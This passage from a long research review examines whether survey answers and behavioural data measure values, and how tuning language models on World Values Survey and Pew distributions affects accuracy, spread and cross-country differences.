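With both reliabilities at 0.45, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation from 0.11 to 0.24. Even with perfect measurement, most of the variation in how much people send would be unrelated to their answers to the trust question.

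The game is not a neutral standard either. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, argue that both the question and the game measure trust in strangers, which they regard as a distinctively Western form of trust. People elsewhere may rely more on family, reputation and long commitment. Part of their evidence is that trust in strangers is higher in countries with effective institutions (an average correlation of 0.37 across five measures). But this could equally be because good courts and police make strangers safer to trust, as an experiment they cite suggests. Their stronger point is that people with low scores may have little trust in strangers but still trust others.

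Armin Falk and his colleagues tested questions for the Global Preferences Survey against behaviour before fielding it. They had about 400 German students play games for real money and answer a long list of survey questions, then kept the questions that best predicted the students' choices in the games. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (2018) describes how interviewers then put the selected questions to about 80,000 people in 76 countries. People whose answers showed more patience tended to save more and have more education, much as economists would expect.

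The survey's measures of trust, reciprocity and altruism nevertheless failed to predict how often people in different countries reported lost wallets. Its trust question, whether people "have only the best intentions", was chosen to predict the first move in a trust game, not whether someone would return a stranger's property. A question that separates generous German students from selfish ones also may not separate Germans from Moroccans, because a standard shared by everyone in the validation sample does not affect differences within that sample but could affect differences between countries.

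### GLOBE's negative correlations

The GLOBE study, led by Robert House, asked about 17,000 managers in 62 societies how things are in their society and how they should be, on nine dimensions. Across countries, the two sets of answers correlated negatively on seven dimensions, reaching about −0.6 for uncertainty avoidance. The exceptions were gender equality and loyalty to family and close groups. If people's values shaped their societies, countries that value something should tend to practise it, and the correlations would be positive.

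GLOBE measured both values and "practices" by surveying managers. Its "practices" scores record how managers described their compatriots, not observed behaviour, so a difference between the two scores does not show a gap between what people say and what they do.

In 2009 Robbert Maseland and André van Hoorn proposed that people who say how things should be are really saying how much more they want. A person with plenty of rules may value order highly and still not want another rule. Suppose that values and practices each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at +0.5 across countries, but that people's answers record the value minus the practice:

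correlation of answers with practices = (0.5 − 1) / √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5) = −0.5

A moderately positive relationship becomes an equally strong negative one. Paul Brewer and Sunil Venaik disputed this explanation, and gender equality fits it poorly, because managers in more equal societies also wanted more equality. Taras, Steel and Kirkman instead proposed that the questionnaire leads people to answer "should be" with "as is" in mind. Peng and his co-authors' deprivation account of Chinese and American values is similar, except that it treats longing for what people lack as a real value.

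Some common survey targets mean different things depending on which of these explanations is right. The map's question about authority is whether *more* respect for it would be a good thing. A respondent in a very deferential country could say no because she values authority less than other people do, or because she thinks her country already has enough respect for it. A model trained on her answer would learn the first reading. The question about national goals is ambiguous in the same way, because fighting rising prices is likely to seem more urgent when prices are rising.

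### Is talk cheap?

In *Talk Is Cheap* (2014), the sociologists Colin Jerolmack and Shamus Khan argue that researchers commit an "attitudinal fallacy" when they infer what people do from what they say. People act in particular situations and in front of others, and an interview removes both conditions. Jerolmack and Khan recommend watching people instead.

In the classic study, Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple in the early 1930s, and only one of 251 hotels and restaurants turned them away. When he later wrote to the same places, more than 90% of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. In a more recent study, Devah Pager and Lincoln Quillian described an applicant with a drug conviction to Milwaukee employers, and about 62% said they were likely to hire him, whether he was black or white. When trained testers with such a record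 applied for jobs, employers called back 17% of the white testers and 5% of the black ones.

Stephen Vaisey replied in the same journal that the attitudinal fallacy is a fallacy, because attitudes often do predict behaviour. Psychologists had already worked out much about when they do. Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued in 1977 that an attitude predicts an act well only if the two are equally specific. LaPiere's letter asked about Chinese guests in general, while the clerks met a pleasant, well-dressed couple with a white professor. Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard showed how much specificity can matter in a 1979 study in which they asked women four increasingly precise questions and checked two years later who had used the contraceptive pill.

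| Attitude towards | Correlation with use of the pill |
|---|---|
| Birth control | 0.08 |
| Birth control pills | 0.32 |
| Using birth control pills | 0.53 |
| Using them during the next two years | 0.57 |

Carlin and colleagues found the same thing with trust. When the question and the game both named the group to be trusted, such as Catalans or supporters of a particular party, the correlation between the two in Spain rose from 0.05 to 0.40. Surveys can match behaviour even more closely when they reproduce the actual choice. Tannenbaum and colleagues cite a study by Jens Hainmueller and others of Swiss towns that had voted on individual immigrants' citizenship applications. In a survey that showed respondents pairs of similar applicants, the effects of applicants' characteristics differed from those in the real votes by about two percentage points on average.

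General attitudes do predict general patterns of behaviour. In a 1974 study by Fishbein and Ajzen, students' attitudes to religion correlated at about 0.14 with any single religious act, such as praying before meals, but at more than 0.6 with the total of 100 acts. The students reported those acts themselves, so some of the agreement may reflect self-image, but totals also average out the chance circumstances that affect a single act.

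The reply defends attitude questions as a method, but it gives less support to using survey answers as alignment targets. Most World Values Survey questions are general, while people consult chatbots about particular situations. Egyptians' answers about whether divorce is justifiable may show fairly well how the country regards divorce overall, but they are a poor guide to what an Egyptian woman would want to hear about her own marriage.

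### Training models on behaviour

Some AI researchers propose using data on people's behaviour instead of their stated values. In *ALPHA*, an AAAI conference paper, Bhattacharyya, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built a dataset called ALPHA50M from about 1.5 million advertisements in Meta's public archive, which lists the share of each ad's audience by American state, age group and sex. They turned this into 50 million training examples, in which a model might predict which group an ad appeals to, or rewrite an ad that did well with one group to suit another.

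Ad audience data are plentiful and recent, and people scrolling past advertisements are not trying to impress an interviewer. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also report that groups with similar ad audiences hold similar opinions in Pew surveys, with correlations of 0.87 for pairs of regions and 0.65 for pairs of age and sex groups. But this similarity may show that two regions have similar views on abortion without showing what those views are.

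It is also doubtful that the data record users' behaviour. The paper refers to likes, shares and comments, but the audience figures count the people who were shown each ad. Who sees an ad depends on the advertiser's targeting and on Meta's delivery system. Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and others showed in 2019 that this system can skew an audience by sex and race even when the advertiser targets everyone equally. The researchers adjusted only for the size of each group in the census. If young women were 6% of the population but 9% of the platform's users, an ad shown to users at random would look 1.5 times as interesting to them as to the average person.

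The models trained on this data did improve on GlobalOpinionQA. Vicuna, in the third column, is another version of the same base models, tuned on conversations that ChatGPT users had shared.

| Size of model | Llama 2 chat | Vicuna | ALPHA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 83.6 | 84.9 | 86.7 |
| 13 billion | 84.0 | 87.0 | 87.3 |
| 70 billion | 83.6 | – | 86.3 |

ALPHA's training also included shared conversations, to preserve the models' ability to chat. At 13 billion parameters, Vicuna achieves nine-tenths of ALPHA's gain over the chat model without any advertisements, though less than half at the smaller size. The ads were all aimed at Americans, so the improvement can't come from evidence of how people in other countries behave. Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the models learned about other cultures from America's diverse population. The extra training may also have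 made the models spread their probabilities more evenly, which would bring them closer to almost any country's answers.

The larger problem is that the evaluation is circular. The argument for using behaviour is that survey answers are a flawed guide to values, but the paper's main evidence of success is a closer match to survey answers. If Americans overstate how often they go to church, a model scores higher if it overstates this too. An independent test would be whether the model predicts behaviour it was given no data on, such as in which countries people return lost wallets.

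### Conduct that people disown

Even perfect records of what everybody does would mix values with prices, habits and constraints. In 2008 about 63% of Californian voters backed a ban on cramped cages for laying hens, at a time when most eggs on sale came from caged birds. Voting and shopping are both behaviour, but here they suggest opposite conclusions about how much people value hen welfare. A shopper who buys a better egg pays its whole price and changes almost nothing, whereas a vote for the ban could help change the whole industry, with everyone sharing the cost.

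Habit makes even one person's behaviour differ from their stated values. In a 2015 American government survey, 68% of adult smokers said they wanted to quit and more than half had tried to in the past year, but about 7% had succeeded. A model aligned to smokers' purchases would recommend cigarettes. The attempts to quit make it hard for economists who prefer observed choices to dismiss the stated wish as mere talk.

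Constraints on behaviour matter most where surveys are already weak. List experiments suggest that some people under repressive governments hide their opinions from pollsters. They have more reason to hide them in public, so the absence of protest is weaker evidence that people are content than a cautious survey answer is.

For a developer, the choice of evidence depends on what the model is supposed to get right.

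| What the model should get right | More suitable evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| How often people do something | Counts, diaries and official records | The same act may differ in meaning between countries |
| What people will choose in a given situation | Past choices, or questions about that very choice | Prices and options change |
| What people think is right or should be legal | Survey answers | The errors in wording, scales and candour |
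| What people would endorse on reflection | Questions put after information and discussion | Few countries have such data, and the organisers choose the information |

The value surveys belong in the third row, but developers often use them as if they belonged in the fourth. Advertising data belong at best in the second row, for predicting the audiences of other advertisements. A model that helps someone quit smoking needs information about her conduct, namely that she smokes, and her own statement that she wishes she didn't.

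## Experiments that tune or score language models on survey data

Survey answers are easier to train on than records of behaviour because each question has a fixed list of options and a known share of people who chose each one. Tuning on them brings models closer to survey data, even for countries and questions outside the training set. However, the tuned models' answers tend to lose much of the variety found in people's answers, and an overall similarity score can hide this loss.

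### How tuning works

Cao and colleagues trained their models on 6,841 combinations of a country and a question from the World Values Survey. For each combination, a program carries out these steps:

1. It gives the model the question, the lettered options, an instruction to answer as someone from the country would, and the opening of a reply that has to continue with a letter.
2. It reads off the model's raw score for each letter and converts the scores into probabilities.
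3. It computes a loss, which measures how far these probabilities are from the recorded shares.
4. It changes a small set of added weights so that the loss falls, and leaves the original weights alone.

The two formulas are:

probability of an option = e^(its score) / sum of e^(score) over all options

loss = sum over options of human share × ln(human share / model's probability)

The loss is zero only when the two distributions are identical. In Andorra, 15.2% of people were very interested in politics, 29.0% somewhat, 28.3% not very and 27.5% not at all. Suppose an untuned model gives these options probabilities of 5%, 70%, 20% and 5%. The loss is 0.48, and nearly all of it comes from "not at all", where the model's probability is furthest below the human share. Training changes each option's score in proportion to the human share minus the model's probability, so the score for "somewhat"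 falls the most and the score for "not at all" rises the most.

### Gains on new countries, questions and surveys

Cao and colleagues trained language models on 150 survey questions in 46 countries, then tested them on other countries and on about 60 new questions, mostly about politics. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B Instruct, where 1 is a perfect match. For the last column, they replaced the country in the prompt with a random one.

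| Test | Before tuning | After tuning | After tuning, random country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| African countries, training questions | 0.650 | 0.881 | 0.826 |
| Medium-GDP countries, training questions | 0.657 | 0.890 | 0.833 |
| Training countries, new questions | 0.585 | 0.777 | 0.756 |
| African countries, new questions | 0.589 | 0.783 | 0.751 |
| Medium-GDP countries, new questions | 0.584 | 0.784 | 0.764 |

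The gains are large and carry over to Pew's questions. On data from ten countries, the same model's similarity rose from 0.617 to 0.767. Its most probable answer matched the most common human answer on 56% of questions, up from 47%.

The last column shows that, across the seven models, between about half and nine-tenths of the average gain remains when the prompt names a random country. This suggests that much of what the models learn is how survey answers are usually distributed in any country. Cao and colleagues stress that tuned models lose more than untuned ones when the country is wrong, so they have also learned something about countries. But on new questions, naming the right country adds only 0.02 to 0.03. Shuffling the answer options worsens the tuned Llama model's results about as much as naming the wrong country does.

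The 35 questions on religion and ethics, including those on God, abortion and homosexuality, served only to monitor training. They appear in none of the WVS tests above, so these results provide little evidence about the questions where a match with national values matters most.

Cao and colleagues advise against using any language model to simulate survey results today, because even the best ones made systematic errors and varied less from country to country than people do. Their tuned models can also do only this one task. The researchers leave for later work the question of whether such training would make a general chatbot better aligned with anyone.

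Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, report the most encouraging results. They tuned models with the same kind of loss on 3,229 questions from Pew's American panel, with answers broken down by group, such as people living in the South. They tested the models on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. For Llama 3 70B, the Wasserstein distance from the human answers fell from 0.160 with the best prompt to 0.096 after tuning. Giving every option an equal share would score 0.208, and a fresh sample of the same respondents would score about 0.033. Tuning therefore closed about half of the gap between the best prompt and a fresh sample. On Pew topics outside the training data, it closed about 40% of the gap.

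This success shows that tuning can teach a model more than the style of one questionnaire. But all the respondents were Americans, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can learn differences between countries.

### Spread of answers within a country

Ziaei had models predict how individual WVS respondents answered survey questions. Each prompt described a real respondent in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and position on the two axes of the Inglehart-Welzel map, and the model predicted that person's answer to one of six questions. Ziaei compared 10,000 predictions with the real answers in 12 countries. To measure how much of the variation in the real answers each model preserved, Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers.

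The most accurate model started as Tulu 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers had trained to follow instructions and then to match human preferences. Ziaei tuned it further with preference training on 100,000 answers to 15 other questions. Each example paired the respondent's own answer, marked as preferred, with a different respondent's answer, marked as rejected.

| Model or rule | Correct answers | Spread kept | Wasserstein distance |
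|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B before any such training | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3 after instruction training | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3 after preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| The same, tuned on the WVS | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Always the question's most common answer | 52.6% | 0 | – |
| Always the country's most common answer | 63.2% | 0 | – |

The tuned model's accuracy of 57.9% is only about five points higher than that of predictions that ignore the respondent. Its answers also had just half the spread of the human answers. The share was 70 to 87% for the five Western countries, but 16% for Ethiopia and 11% for Nigeria, where it gave 660 people almost the same answers. It answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents when asked whether a man can be justified in beating his wife, although real answers in Kenya vary widely.

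Tuning on the WVS still brought the model closer to the human distributions, reducing the average distance from 0.69 to 0.55. A narrower distribution can be a better match if its centre moves closer to the centre of the human distribution. But the original Llama model, without any survey tuning, had an average distance of 0.52, and the estimates are too uncertain to show which of these two models was closer.

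Instruction training cut the spread by just over half, from 1.22 to 0.59, before anyone used survey data. It raised accuracy by less than one point. The original model's spread was about the same for Western and non-Western countries. After instruction training, it was 0.81 for Western countries and 0.43 for non-Western countries.

Selecting models by how often they predict individual respondents' answers correctly tends to favor models whose answers vary less than the population's. Suppose 60% of a country's respondents choose one answer, 30% another and 10% a third. A model that always gives the most common answer is right 60% of the time. A model that draws its answers at random from the country's true distribution is right only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²).

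Even an ideal predictor would lose some spread, because a 60-word description leaves out most of what makes people differ. Ziaei estimates that a predictor that gave the average answer for each description would keep about 0.31 of the spread. Nigeria and Ethiopia fall well below their own limits, so the model's answers left out differences that the descriptions contained. Britain's 0.87 is far above its limit of 0.35, but the higher figure isn't necessarily better. The model always gave its single most probable answer, so its predictions for Britons varied only with the descriptions, which explain only about an eighth of the real variation there.

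Simple repairs helped little. Making the model choose answers more randomly changed only 3.7% of them. Taking 5% of the answers from a smaller untuned model raised the spread from 0.51 to 0.62 on a held-out part of the test data, but the spread for Nigeria reached only 0.36. In another experiment, Ziaei rewarded a smaller model for each answer according to how common that answer was among people in the country. A model earns the most reward this way by always giving the most common answer, and the spread fell to 0.21. The loss that Cao and Suh used avoids this problem because a model can minimise it only by matching the whole distribution of answers. Some of the damage therefore comes from training on individual answers rather than from survey data itself.

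### Differences between countries after tuning

Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tuned six smaller models on the individual answers of WVS respondents from 14 countries. All six improved at predicting other respondents' answers, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The researchers also measured how much a model's answers differed between people from different countries. Human answers scored 37.9 on this measure. The models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before tuning and below 11 afterwards, with one version of Gemma 2 at 0.5.

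That human figure overstates how much cultures differ, because it compares individuals. Two countries that each split evenly on a yes-or-no question would score 50, even though their overall answers are the same. But the score can come close to zero only if differences between countries nearly disappear along with differences between individuals, so the loss of cultural differences is real.

The tuned models didn't always choose the majority answer. On trust in people of another nationality, 53.8% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", yet nearly all the tuned models answered "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this answer is a safe choice because it is close to most people's answers. That can't be the whole explanation, since an option that more than half of people choose always has the smallest average distance from everyone's answers.

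Adilazuarda and colleagues (2025), whose work Libovický summarises, also found that training on the WVS can make a model represent different cultures as more alike and can damage its factual knowledge. Cao and colleagues found that tuning slightly increased the differences between countries in the base version of Llama 3 but reduced them in the instruction-trained version. After tuning, both versions' answers were less varied than people's.

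A developer might try to avoid this by tuning only on the groups that a model represents worst. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, took this approach with the question on the importance of God. They compared three models with 63 groups of Americans, Slovaks and Chinese people, defined by sex, age and education. The Polish model Bielik was furthest from certain groups of Americans. For example, for men aged 30 to 49 with a medium education, it chose 5 on the ten-point scale nine times in ten, while 37% of the men surveyed chose 10.

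The researchers then trained Bielik on fewer than 1,200 answers that its five worst-matched groups had given to other questions. Training took less than 15 minutes, cut the average error by 16.8% and improved the match for all five groups. But after training, the five worst-matched groups were all older Chinese people. The experiment covers only one question, but it is a good reason to check every group after tuning on a few.

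### Correlations between questions

The loss that Cao and colleagues used treats each question separately, so it doesn't train a model on which opinions go together. A model can therefore match a country's answer percentages on every question and still combine opinions in ways that don't reflect the population. For example, if half of a country supports higher taxes and half supports stricter immigration rules, these could be the same people or two separate groups, and the percentages would be identical.

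*Beyond Marginal Distributions* compares two ways of getting a small model, Phi-3, to answer as ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. One version got the group's name in the prompt. The other was trained further on Reddit posts by members of the group, not on survey answers. The trained version matched World Values Survey (WVS) distributions better than the prompted version for eight of the ten groups.

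The researchers then calculated how strongly each pair of 175 questions correlates across the groups' average answers, for both people and models. They scored each model by how well its correlations correlated with the human ones, with 1 being a perfect match. The trained version scored only 0.09 and the prompted one 0.16, while two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other. When the researchers combined questions into topics, the trained version fell to −0.02 and the prompted one rose to 0.24. The trained version was therefore worse at reproducing the links between questions, even though it did better on single questions. The test covers only differences among ten groups, so it can't show whether a model captures how opinions combine within one person.

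### Metrics and noise

Libovický compared models' answers with American WVS answers on three measures: the squared distance between average answers, the divergence that Cao and colleagues used as a loss, and the distance between two tables of correlations among questions. Lower values on all three mean a closer match. For these results, Libovický had the models reason before answering and sampled many replies.

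| | Squared distance | Divergence | Distance between correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.022 | 0.26 | 1.62 |
| Llama 3 | 0.059 | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.062 | 1.13 | 1.25 |
| EuroLLM | 0.125 | 0.97 | 1.74 |
| Pairs of countries | 0.009 to 0.069 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 0.64 to 0.95 |

EuroLLM comes last on squared distance and second on divergence. Mistral looks as close to the United States as some Western countries do on the first two measures, but its correlations are further from the American ones than those of Llama 3 or Qwen. A change in method can also improve one measure and worsen another. When Llama 3 answered with only a number, sampling its replies instead of taking the most probable one improved its squared distance from 0.098 to 0.073 but worsened its divergence from 1.71 to 2.99.

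The correlation measure treats repeated conversations with one model as if they were different respondents, although the prompts didn't ask the model to answer as any particular person. A poor score may only mean that random variation in one model's answers doesn't resemble disagreement among people.

Nguyen and Ahmad asked whether models' answers are steady enough to compare in the first place. In their rerun of the map exercise, they varied the random seed, tried 30 wordings of the instructions and calculated:

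noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across seeds + spread across rewordings) / spread between models

The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 measurable combinations of model and question. In those cases, a model's own answers varied more than the models differed from one another. Larger models were not necessarily more consistent, since GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on two.

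The threshold is strict because the ratio adds the two sources of noise together. If the spreads across seeds and rewordings were 0.3 and 0.8 and the models differed by 1.0, the ratio would be 1.1 and the answers would fail. Combining the spreads as independent errors would give 0.85, and the same answers would pass. The signal is the difference between models, not between countries, so a ratio above 1 can just mean that all the models agree. Even so, changes in tone alone caused shifts of up to 2.4 map units, which are too large to ignore when a study reports a model's position to two decimal places.

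The wording of the question also affected the results. Nguyen and Ahmad had first asked about "the role of God", because one model often refused to answer the original question. That version was the noisiest of the ten. With the survey's wording, "How important is God", the median ratio fell from 1.45 to 0.95.

They also describe an earlier study by Khan and colleagues (2025), who tested five leading models and found three kinds of failure. Results changed with how the researchers asked the questions (stability), and prompts couldn't reliably make a model represent a given culture (steerability). Alignment on some topics also didn't predict alignment on others (extrapolability), so a model that scores well on politics may not score well on religion.

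### Refusals

In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, Llama 3.1 8B refused to answer the questions on homosexuality and abortion under all 30 wordings, and AceGPT, a model for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Neither model has a position on the map because a position requires answers to all ten questions. The refused questions are ones that separate countries most clearly.

More recent models also refuse to answer, at very different rates. When Wightman and colleagues put European Social Survey questions to their ten models, Claude Opus 4.7 gave no usable answer 20.8% of the time, compared with 4.6% for GPT-5.5 and 1.2% for DeepSeek V4. In Wedgwood and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 79% of WVS questions when predicting what someone from a named country would say, while GPT-5.4 answered 97%.

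If researchers leave refusals out, each model is scored on a different set of questions, and a model that refuses often may not be scored on the hardest ones. The effect can be small. When Wightman and colleagues recalculated their scores using only the questions all ten models had answered, no score changed by more than about 0.03. But the eight questions they dropped were mostly about controversial subjects or specific institutions, so the recalculated scores cover those topics less well.

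Declining to take a side on abortion may be sensible for a chatbot with users in many countries, but survey scoring can only treat a refusal as a missing or wrong answer.

### Results that hold up across studies

The best-supported finding is that models' answers lean towards those of rich Western societies. Nguyen and Ahmad measured a lot of noise, but every model they could place fell in the self-expression half of the map, including four built in China. The models' average position was within 0.4 map units of where Tao and colleagues had placed earlier GPT models. Czolgowski and Iyasele found that, of all the pairings of model and country in their study, the Chinese model Qwen3-4B and Chinese respondents matched worst.

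Wightman and colleagues found a similar lean using a different survey, newer interviews from 2023 and 2024, and newer models. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better-educated Europeans, and of people in more Western countries. Using a different survey also reduces the worry that models have memorised WVS results, which researchers have published and discussed for decades.

The lean is unlikely to be noise, because it appears in so many models and in more than one survey. Part of it might come from the language of the questions, since both studies asked them all in English. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore attribute the lean more to how researchers usually run the test than to the training data.

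Prompting can bring models' answers closer to survey data without training. Wedgwood and colleagues asked models either to answer as someone from a country or to predict how such a person would answer. Asking for a prediction moved GPT-5.4's answers 0.073 closer to the WVS distributions, from a starting distance of 0.343, while role-play moved them 0.031 closer. Predictions also worked better for Gemini and Qwen, but made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The starting distances look large partly because they compare single answers with distributions. If a country splits evenly on a yes-or-no question, any single answer is 0.5 away.

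The improvement was greatest for religion, gender roles and work, and smallest for trust in institutions and democracy. People in repressive countries also have most reason to hide their views on the questions where it was smallest, so a poor match on those questions could mean that either the model or the survey misrepresents the country.

Describing a person's values as well as their age and sex should also help a model predict their answers, and the human data give some support for this. Ziaei calculated how much more accurately one can guess a respondent's answer after learning whether they are low, middling or high on the self-expression axis. The gain was 7.0 percentage points for whether men make better political leaders, 1.7 for homosexuality and 0.1 for wife-beating. The first two gains are partly circular, because the WVS uses answers to those questions to calculate the axis. Every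 model in Ziaei's study received descriptions of values, so the study can't show how much they improved the models' predictions.

Models seem to predict people's answers well when given much richer descriptions of them. Ziaei cites an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2024), who gave a model the transcripts of two-hour interviews with individual Americans. The model predicted their General Social Survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves reproduced those answers two weeks later. Interviewing each person is far too expensive for most countries, but the result suggests that models predict people poorly in part because they are given so little information about them.

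### Error in the target

Park's retest shows how often people answer the same question differently, and Suh's comparison with a fresh sample shows how much the results depend on who was interviewed. The other studies treat the recorded answers as correct. None of these designs could detect a mistranslated question or a polite lie, because a second interview or sample would reproduce the same error.

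Testing a model on held-out countries won't reveal a survey error that also occurs in those countries. Suppose 40% of people in every country agree with a statement, but one in ten of those who disagree say they agree, out of courtesy to the interviewer. Surveys will then record 46% agreement in every country. A model tuned on some of the countries will predict 46% for the rest and get a perfect score, while a model that predicts the true 40% will score worse.

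Transfer between surveys is a better check, but only for errors that the surveys don't share. Pew's American panel answers online, while the General Social Survey relied mainly on interviewers for decades, so Suh and colleagues' results are unlikely to depend on how people behave in front of an interviewer. The WVS and Pew's international surveys have more in common, including face-to-face interviews in many countries, so Cao and colleagues' success with Pew questions is weaker evidence.

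To measure how such errors spread, researchers could shift the recorded answers in half of the training countries by a known amount and tune a model on the altered data. They could then check how much of the shift appears in the model's predictions for countries whose data they left unchanged. None of the experiments described here included such a test.

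## What the errors do to the argument for matching national surveys

Tuning experiments measure how far a model moves towards a survey, but the reason for tuning it is to move it towards the people surveyed. Researchers who favour distributional matching seldom write out the argument that links the two. It needs four premises:

1. People in a country have a distribution of values on the matter in question.
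2. The survey records that distribution.
3. Moving a model's answers towards the record moves them towards the values.
4. A model whose answers are closer to a country's values is better for the people who live there.

The first premise is fairly safe for questions about God or abortion, but doubtful for subjects that most people have never considered and for words such as "democracy" that respondents understand differently. Most of the problems with translation, answer scales, respondents comparing themselves with compatriots, fear and sampling count against the second premise. No survey satisfies that premise exactly, so the argument depends on how large the error can be before the third premise fails.

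The fourth premise is a moral claim, so evidence about measurement neither supports nor undermines it. Even if every Kenyan who rated wife-beating had understood the question perfectly and answered candidly, one could still deny that a chatbot in Kenya should express their average tolerance of 3.44 on the ten-point scale. Equally, proving the Kenyan figure wrong gives no reason to think that matching the right figure would be bad. Durmus and colleagues add that it is unclear what a model should do when people within a country disagree.

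### How accurate the survey has to be

The condition for the third premise comes from the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Both the Wasserstein distance and the dissimilarity index obey it. If "error" stands for the distance between the survey's record and the true distribution, then:

distance from tuned model to truth ≤ distance from tuned model to survey + error

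distance from untuned model to truth ≥ distance from untuned model to survey − error

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

improvement towards the truth ≥ gain towards the survey − 2 × error

Tuning is therefore certain to bring a model closer to the truth only if the gain exceeds twice the survey's error. With a smaller gain, whether it does depends on where the truth lies. Suppose a country's true average on a ten-point question is 5, the survey recorded 6, and a developer tunes three models until they average exactly 6.

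| Average before tuning | Gain towards the survey | Distance from truth before | Distance from truth after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

The models that started at 5.5 and 6.5 gained the same half point, but one ended up further from the truth and the other closer. Knowing the direction of an error can be as useful as knowing its size. If people in a repressive country overstate their trust in the government, a developer can safely lower the answers of a model that expresses even more trust than the survey records, but raising the answers of a model that expresses less is riskier.

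### An example with published figures

Ziaei's most accurate model was 0.69 scale points from the WVS answers before tuning and 0.55 after. The gain is 0.14, so an improvement is certain only if the survey's average error is below 0.07. The error would reach 0.07 if 7% of recorded answers were one step away from the respondents' true answers.

Nobody knows the WVS's actual error, but Glas and Kostenko's comparison with the Arab Barometer gives a minimum error for at least one of the two surveys. On three questions with four answer options, about 16% of respondents would have to change their answers for the surveys to agree. Each would have to move at least one step, so the surveys are at least 0.16 scale points apart. By the triangle inequality, their errors add up to at least that much, so at least one survey is off by 0.08 or more, slightly above the limit of 0.07.

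The comparison is rough. Both figures are in scale points, but Ziaei's is an average over 71 combinations of country and question, on scales of four and ten points. Only the question about men as political leaders appears in both studies, and none of Ziaei's twelve countries is Arab. The two Arab surveys sometimes used different wordings or interviewed people in different years, so some of the gap may not be error. The Arab Barometer may also have been the less accurate survey. The gap also varied widely, implying a minimum error of less than 0.05 in Iraq in 2013 and more than 0.10 in Algeria in 2013–14.

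Chance alone could account for all the error Ziaei allows. The 10,000 test answers average about 140 per combination of country and question. If answers on a four-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of their mean is about 0.08, compared with less than 0.03 for a full national sample of 1,000.

Tuning may still have brought the model closer to the truth, even without a guarantee. The limit of 0.07 applies to the least favourable path. If the model had instead moved straight towards the record without overshooting it, it would have moved away from the truth only if the survey's error exceeded 0.62, the midpoint between 0.69 and 0.55. Ziaei's model didn't take the straight path, because the spread of its answers also shrank, from 0.64 to 0.50 of the human spread. On these figures, tuning probably helped on average, but we can't be confident that it helped in any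 particular country.

### Replies in defence of imperfect surveys

Defenders can point out that countries sometimes differ by more than any plausible error. Czolgowski and Iyasele chose the question on the importance of God for this reason. On its scale of 1 to 10, the average answer is 2.8 in China, where 52% of respondents chose 1, and 6.7 in the United States, where 39% chose 10. Sokolov put the largest bias on a single question at about a third of the scale, which would be 3 points here, less than the gap of 3.9. A developer can be confident that Chinese and American answers to this question should differ, even if the wording suits Christians better than Buddhists.

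The same data show the limits of this reply. Slovakia's average is 6.4, only 0.3 below the American average. With about 1,200 Slovak and 2,500 American respondents, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but a slightly stronger word in one translation could produce it. The survey is much better evidence for the contrast between China and the United States than for the exact figure for any of the three countries.

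Another reply is that errors partly cancel, which is true in some uses. If a survey overstates agreement by ten points on one question and understates it by ten on another, an index that averages the two is correct. But a model matched to each question separately is wrong by ten points on both, and these errors can't offset each other because distances are never negative. The errors in the Arab surveys also don't look random, since the Arab Barometer tended to record higher averages than the WVS.

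Defenders also argue that a survey only has to be a better target than developers' unmeasured opinions. If tuning makes a model match the survey result perfectly, it moves the model by its full starting distance from that result. The model is then certain to end up closer to the population's actual values if that distance was more than twice the survey's error. Some models start very far away. On the importance of God, the Chinese model Qwen3-4B differed from Chinese respondents by 0.436 of the scale, or 3.9 points.

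This is a good argument for correcting models that are badly wrong, but developers have more than two options. Anthropic trained the model that Durmus and colleagues tested partly on a published list of principles. Some of the principles came from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and others encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. Nobody measured public support for that list, but anyone can read it and object. A developer can also use a survey to check a model for bias without training the model on it, which avoids side effects such as the loss of factual knowledge that Libovický mentions.

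The strongest reply is that a flawed survey can still reveal a large skew. Durmus and colleagues' model almost never preferred a strong economy to a good democracy, whereas 41.2% of Americans did. Survey error could account for this gap only if nearly all of those Americans had misreported their view. The direction of the gap is more certain than its size, because models trained on human feedback tend to put most of their probability on one option.

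Smaller gaps can be convincing when they cover many questions. Wightman and colleagues found that models' answers were 0.09 closer to Swedes' answers than to Bulgarians' on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences between countries barely shrank when they reweighted the national samples to have a similar mix of education, income, religion and other characteristics. For survey error to explain the Swedish-Bulgarian gap, errors on dozens of questions would have to shift the results in the same direction. A national response style could cause that, though extreme responding doesn't seem to explain this gap.

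### How much accuracy each use needs

The same inequality applies when comparing two models. The model closer to the survey is certain to be closer to the country's true distribution only if the two models' distances from the survey differ by more than twice the survey's error. Detecting a skew is easier, because any model whose distance from the survey exceeds the error must differ from the true distribution.

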